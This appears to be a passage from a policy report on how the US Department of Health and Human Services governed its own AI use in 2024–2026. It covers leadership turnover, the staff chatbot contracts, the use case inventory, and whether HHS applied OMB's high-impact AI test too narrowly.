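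Meghan Dierks received the permanent appointment, and MeriTalk reported her as CAIO alongside new chief technology and data officers. She did not hold the job long under the new administration. In spring 2025 Politico reported that it had gone to Peter Bowman-Davis, a senior adviser in Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s office who was on leave from Yale. HHS declined to comment on personnel matters, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief*, so his appointment remains unconfirmed. By August 2025 HHS listed Clark Minor as acting CAIO. Minor, who came to HHS from the data company Palantir, had also been its Chief Information Officer (CIO) since May.

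On March 31, 2026, HHS moved the CAIO's office back under the CIO, along with the technology and data officers (HHS, 2026). By then, Minor had held both the CAIO and CIO jobs for at least seven months, so the announcement partly formalized an existing arrangement.

### Should the CIO also run AI?

HHS gave two main reasons for the 2026 move. The CIO already has legal responsibility for the department's IT, cybersecurity and data operations, and the health IT office could now concentrate on standards and certification for the sector. Minor argued that having the AI, technology and data functions "together under one roof" would speed up work on shared platforms and protect systems better. Chapter 7 gives this argument some support, because under the 2024 arrangement the OCAIO had to work on every security review with a separate CIO's office, which controlled the networks that any department-wide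 tool would run on.

Combining the roles also has drawbacks. Questions such as whether a model treats patients fairly, or whether a caseworker should rely on its score, are not mainly about IT. The 2024 arrangement put AI policy for HHS and for the health sector in one office. The 2026 arrangement separated them again, so the health IT office leads coordination on AI in clinical care and the CAIO is responsible for the department's own systems. HHS expects the offices to work closely together, as it also did in 2024.

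A CAIO who reports to the CIO can still object to a rollout, but when one person holds both jobs, the official who wants to deploy a tool quickly also decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Wang and colleagues found that such double appointments are common in government.

Turnover at HHS makes it riskier for one person to hold both jobs, because a single departure leaves both vacant. The CIO appointed in 2022 was the department's eighth in seven years, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Jamison (2026) reported in *David Hong Named Acting CIO at HHS After Clark Minor Exit* that acting officials filled six of the eight senior positions in the CIO's office early in 2026.

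### Minor's exit and the missing names

In July 2026, the department's technology leadership page began to list David Hong, previously CIO Clark Minor's principal deputy, as acting CIO. The exact date of Minor's exit and the reason for it are not public. HHS did not answer questions about the timing, according to Dille's *HHS CIO Clark Minor Departs*. Jamison reported that Minor would stay on as an adviser during the transition.

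On July 28, 2026, the leadership page of HHS (2026) marked the chief technology officer's post as vacant but did not list the CAIO's post. The most senior AI official on the page was Arman Sharma, the Deputy CAIO, whose duties include AI policy and adoption across the department. Sharma may have been doing the CAIO's work, but a deputy's title does not establish that. Who held the CAIO post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

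O'Neill left the administration in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Acting CDC director, a top deputy to RFK Jr. at HHS* (2026), and it is also unclear who led the AI Governance Board after that, or whether it met. That same week, Kennedy put Chris Klomp, a senior Medicare official, in charge of all the department's operations as chief counselor, according to HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Enhances Management Team to Accelerate President Trump’s Priorities* (2026). President Trump nominated Klomp as Deputy Secretary in June, according to Edwards's *Trump Nominates Chris Klomp as HHS Deputy Secretary* (2026). If the Senate confirms him, Klomp would chair the board under the 2025 design.

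### Staff chatbots as a test of the system

HHS's most visible decisions about its own AI concerned chatbots for employees. These tools reach staff in every division, so supplying them seems to be among the "major decisions" that the board was meant to oversee.

The department rolled out ChatGPT first, in 2025. The President's AI Action Plan had called for agencies to give frontier models to all employees whose work could benefit from them. In the strategy's opening letter, O'Neill wrote that "our Chief Information Officer and I made ChatGPT available to everyone in the Department". O'Neill also chaired the board, and the Chief Information Officer was acting CAIO, but O'Neill did not mention the board.

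In December 2025 HHS gave its workforce a second chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had offered its services to federal agencies for $1 a year, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The low price made it easy for HHS to start using Claude, but HHS had no assurance about what it would pay to continue.

In early 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic's tools across the government after a clash between the company and the Pentagon, and the FDA began moving Elsa, its staff chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini. No board at HHS could have overruled the President, but the department could plan for replacing a supplier at short notice. The government's position later became less clear. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that in September a Pentagon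 official maintained that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", after the Commerce Secretary had suggested that the company and Trump were "in tune".

On October 19, 2026, HHS issued a notice that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition. The limited contract would keep Claude running while HHS prepared a competition among several suppliers. The notice referred to an existing Claude deployment, so at least part of the department had either kept using Claude through the ban or gone back to it, but HHS has not publicly said which.

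According to the notice, only Claude could meet the department's needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the justification was questionable. She also read the notice as an apparent admission that HHS had become dependent on Claude. Her criticism is persuasive, since HHS had given all staff a rival chatbot the year before. There is a practical case for a short extension, because employees may have built their work around the tool and the discounted deal was due to expire on October 31. But HHS had promised in its strategy that its contracts would "avoid vendor lock-in through open and portable solutions".

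A week after the notice, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a new agreement with Anthropic. Agencies could get 40 percent off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). It is not known whether HHS went ahead with its own contract.

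HHS took a more gradual approach to advanced tools. Kelley (2026) reported in *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* that in June 2026 the department was planning a pilot to learn how these employees would use such tools and what a wider rollout would require. This is closer to the sequence in chapter 7, where testing comes before department-wide use.

The board's part in the chatbot decisions is undocumented. O'Neill named the two people responsible for ChatGPT, but public accounts attribute the Claude rollout and the planned contract only to the department. The board may have discussed these decisions in private, but HHS has not shown what the board advised or whether anyone followed the advice.

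## The AI use case inventory and the high-impact test, 2024 to 2026

HHS's yearly AI use case inventory is the most detailed public record of how the department uses AI. Its labels also offer some evidence of whether HHS applies the rules to individual systems. The 2025 inventory lists 447 uses, and HHS marked two of them as high-impact.

### What an entry records

Each entry describes one purpose for which a division uses or plans to use AI. For 2025, OMB asked agencies to describe the problem, the expected benefits, the AI's outputs and the data behind the model. Agencies also had to name the vendor, give the stage of development and state whether the use had an Authority to Operate and involved personal information. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, for example, listed a ChatGPT pilot that explains legal concepts in plain language and looks for patterns in court rulings on Medicaid services.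 The office gave the problem as "staffing shortages", according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

OMB excludes AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research from the inventory. Agencies can also withhold a use from the public version if the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. Twenty common uses of AI, such as drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code, go on a separate list. An agency can report each of these once, no matter how many offices use it.

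The number of entries doesn't measure how much AI the department uses, because a chatbot open to every employee may add nothing to the total, while a tool that a division is still planning adds a full entry. The count also doesn't reflect how much work each system does. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a test in which a system for answering public records requests processed 44,811 pages in just over 19 hours. A rising count does show that divisions are finding more purposes for AI, or reporting them more fully.

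HHS's public version also has gaps. FedScoop reported many blank fields, and only one entry included the location of its privacy impact assessment, which agencies normally have to publish. HHS also omitted the codes that identify each use, as OMB permits, so a tool is hard to track from year to year if its name changes. The inventory leaves out the fact that the department's dietary website, RealFood.gov, sends visitors to xAI's chatbot Grok with their health questions. It lists xAI only for drafting documents and managing social media. Even so, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution considered HHS's inventory among the more detailed for 2025.

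### From 163 uses to 447

| Inventory | Uses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | More than 200% |
| 2024 | 271 | 66% |
| 2025 | 447 | 65% |

The Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP), formerly ONC, compiled the 2024 inventory. ASTP's *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory* lists 59 uses as initiated, 57 in acquisition or development, 35 in implementation and assessment, 104 in operation (38 percent) and 16 retired. The retired uses included a CDC project that analyzed Reddit posts about sexual health, according to ASTP's *HHS AI Use Case Inventory 2024*. In its December 2025 strategy, HHS described all 271 uses as "active or planned", although 16 had been retired. More than half of the 2025 entries were pilots or not yet deployed.

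The number of AI uses grew fastest at the FDA, where it rose 148 percent from 2024 to 2025. It rose 87 percent at the CDC, 78 percent at CMS and 51 percent at the NIH, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis covered in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. The NIH went from 82 uses to 124 while losing more than 4,000 employees, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026), though many of its projects were still pilots.

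HHS had forecast even faster growth. Its September 2025 compliance plan said the number of uses might "nearly double", which would have meant about 540. The December strategy projected an increase of about 70 percent, to roughly 460, which was close to the result. Both documents were issued on or after the last day of the fiscal year they were forecasting. HHS called the higher figure preliminary, but the difference suggests that it did not yet have a firm count of its own AI uses.

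HHS reported more AI uses than any other agency. The government-wide total grew faster than the HHS total, though, rising 105 percent to 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

### How the high-impact test works

M-25-21 replaced the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" with a single one, high-impact AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo's full title, sets out a test that works roughly as follows:

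1. The agency checks the use against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. As under M-24-10, these include medical care, eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraud.
2. It applies the definition. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health, safety or access to government programs. A use outside the 15 categories can also meet this definition.
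3. If officials decide that a presumed use does not meet the definition, they must notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can reverse the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons.
4. If the use is high-impact, the agency must apply the minimum risk management practices, obtain a waiver from the CAIO or stop using the AI.

The presumption is weaker than it was under M-24-10. That memo's lists applied whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The new list applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the same test the definition of high-impact AI already uses. OMB still did not define "principal basis", and it dropped child protection and adoption matching from the list. It specified that AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but added in a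 footnote that AI can contribute to decisions in a listed field without being a principal basis for them.

M-25-21's minimum practices keep much of M-24-10's list, including testing, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeals. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment, which at least makes one person answerable. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that M-25-21 dropped several earlier safeguards, including plain-language public notice, the chance to opt out and specific duties to find and reduce discrimination.

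The central wording of the waiver standard is the same in both memos, although Langevin also considers the new standard more permissive. The exemption for pilots is a clearer loosening. A pilot of limited scale and duration can go ahead without the full practices if the CAIO certifies it, but the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

Deciding that a use is not high-impact takes less work than waiving a safeguard. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and a report to OMB, and the CAIO must recertify it every year. This may be why waivers are rare. One of the few in 2026 excused an Energy Department document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review.

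### Two high-impact uses at HHS

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reported that HHS had two high-impact systems. ACF planned to use one to verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children. CMS listed the other, an identity-proofing tool called iVeri-Fi. HHS presumed that another 13 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not. None of the four uses that the department had labelled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 carried a high-impact label in 2025.

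High-impact uses made up 23 percent of the inventory at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 percent at the Justice Department and 59 percent at the Department of Veterans Affairs. HHS accounted for about 12 percent of all the government's reported uses but less than half a percent of the 445 high-impact ones.

The labels also determine how much the public learns. OMB asks about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and HHS listed both of its high-impact uses as pre-deployment. This helps explain why HealthLeaders found no answers in the inventory about monitoring for harm, appeals or public feedback. But iVeri-Fi's status is confusing because, according to its entry, a contractor began using the tool in 2024 and it is already part of a system that supports eligibility workers. If the tool already influences real eligibility decisions, the minimum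 practices should apply unless it qualifies as a pilot.

### The refugee office's Palantir tool

One of the four uses that lost their labels belongs to ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied children. Under the settlement of the lawsuit *Ms. L. v. ICE*, when US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) separates a child from a parent or legal guardian, it must send the office certain information about the adult. The information arrives as free text, sometimes with required details missing, and the office used to track it "manually and inconsistently". A tool built with Palantir now extracts the details and checks whether any are missing, so staff can ask CBP for them sooner.

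HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it accepted that the tool fell within a category presumed to be high-impact, but decided that it did not meet the definition of high-impact AI. HHS said the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the margin for error is "extremely low" when children have been separated from their parents. Anex-Ries also questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, and noted that the published justification was only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained more broadly that agencies do not publish their full analyses, so outsiders cannot check them.

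HHS's reading is defensible because copying a parent's name from a notice into a database is not a decision about the child, and OMB's footnote allows for such cases. But the tool also checks completeness, which can affect what staff do next. If it wrongly marks a notice as complete, staff might not ask CBP for the missing details, and the office may take longer to trace a parent. M-25-21 describes this kind of risk in a later section, which mentions AI that performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action", but its definition of high-impact AI does not clearly cover it.

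It is also unclear why the label changed. The weaker presumption in M-25-21 may be part of the reason, but HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Another of the refugee office's tools may really have become less risky. In 2024 HHS listed a system that helped with a backlog of reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care, and recommended which reports to handle first. A similar entry in 2025 covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If ACF removed the ranking, it had a good reason to drop the label, but the two entries may describe different tools.

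### First-pass scoring of scholarship essays

The reason HHS gave for the Palantir tool applies less well to a system planned by its Health Resources and Services Administration, which would use generative AI to read essays from applicants for National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS had labelled this use in 2024. In 2025 it did not list it even as presumed high-impact, so it published no reason for leaving the label off.

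A first score can decide an application if reviewers never look closely at low-scoring essays. Even if they read every essay, the score may influence their judgment. OMB's definition specifically covers access to education, and one of the categories presumed to be high-impact covers requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits". HHS could argue that a scholarship is not a critical benefit, or that reviewers will score each essay afresh, but it has not made either argument.

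The system was still in pre-deployment, so it may not have harmed any applicant. But the label matters most at this stage, because an agency must test a high-impact system and assess its impact before deploying it. Without the label, the division could start using the system to score essays without doing either.

### Possible explanations for the low number

FedScoop acknowledged that the inventory alone cannot show whether HHS misclassified its uses. A large agency can evidently use a lot of AI and report few high-impact cases. NASA labelled only one of its 425 uses high-impact, and the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission labelled none.

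The comparison with Veterans Affairs is also less damaging to HHS because the two departments do different work. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, and its high-impact uses include AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. HHS treats patients too, for example through the Indian Health Service, but much of its work is research, regulation, grants and insurance.

Some agencies may also have applied the high-impact label too widely. The Energy Department first gave it to two of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, then reversed the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office encouraged a narrower reading, advising that some uses of AI to help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

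These explanations account for part of the gap. But NASA is a poor comparison because few of its decisions concern an individual's health or benefits. Wirtschafter observed that HHS has "a category in high-impact built for them", since the definition expressly covers human health and safety. The early stage of many HHS projects does not fully explain the gap either, because an agency can label a use high-impact before deployment, as HHS did with both of its high-impact systems. Low numbers at other agencies also don't prove that a narrow reading is correct. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had also identified no high-impact uses, and that its inspector general called for better classification in September 2026.

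The scholarship tool is the strongest evidence that HHS is applying the test too narrowly. A fuller account of how HHS classified that tool and the 13 ruled-out uses would help answer the question more than comparisons with other agencies would.

### Procedures promised twice

HHS had not finished its method for making these decisions. In its 2024 compliance plan, the department promised a standard procedure for waivers by the end of September 2025. In the plan it issued on September 30, 2025, the last day of fiscal 2025, it promised to develop one "beginning in FY25, and throughout FY26".

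HHS also deferred improvements to the inventory. When ASTP announced the 2024 inventory, it said planning for 2025 improvements was already under way. The September 2025 plan still listed the main improvements as future work: standard procedures for collecting and reporting uses, a common way to categorize them, and "clear metrics" for deciding which might be high-impact. HHS therefore compiled its 2025 inventory while still planning the metrics that should have guided its high-impact labels. The change of administration and the new memo explain some of the delay, but the waiver rules had hardly changed.

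The December strategy proposed to measure progress by the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews. With two such uses, HHS could report only 0, 50 or 100 percent. The measure also gives divisions an incentive to remove the high-impact label from uses they have not assessed, since doing so can raise the percentage. HHS could avoid this by also reporting how many presumed high-impact uses it ruled out, and why. The strategy suggests counting the public summaries of these decisions but does not suggest judging their quality.

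### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses or stop using the AI, and HHS had pledged in its compliance plan to do so.

The response across the government was uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department had paused or ended any use that fell short. HHS and the Justice, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security Departments did not reply and had not posted updated inventories.

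HHS may have had little to report because, by its own classification, it had no high-impact AI in full deployment. The deadline therefore did not require it to switch anything off, and did not test whether it could apply the safeguards to a working system.

Agencies also had to publish a summary of any active waivers by April 3, or state that they had none. Neither appeared on HHS's inventory page in June 2026 or on its main AI page in August, and it is unconfirmed whether HHS has granted any waivers. At Homeland Security, a policy adopted in October 2026 lets the CAIO waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

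It is also unconfirmed whether HHS's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has reviewed the department's labels. GAO has examined the wider rules and urged OMB to address privacy in its AI guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. An auditor with access to HHS's internal records could check things the public cannot, such as how much weight caseworkers give to a tool's output.

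By October 22, 2026, HHS had renamed its AI strategy page "Super Intelligence Strategy & Implementation", but the page still offered only the 2025 strategy and compliance plan. A new compliance plan was not yet due, because M-25-21 requires one only every two years. The AI use case inventory is due every year. In June 2026, the latest inventory on the department's website was the 2025 edition, and it is unconfirmed whether HHS had published the 2026 inventory by early December.
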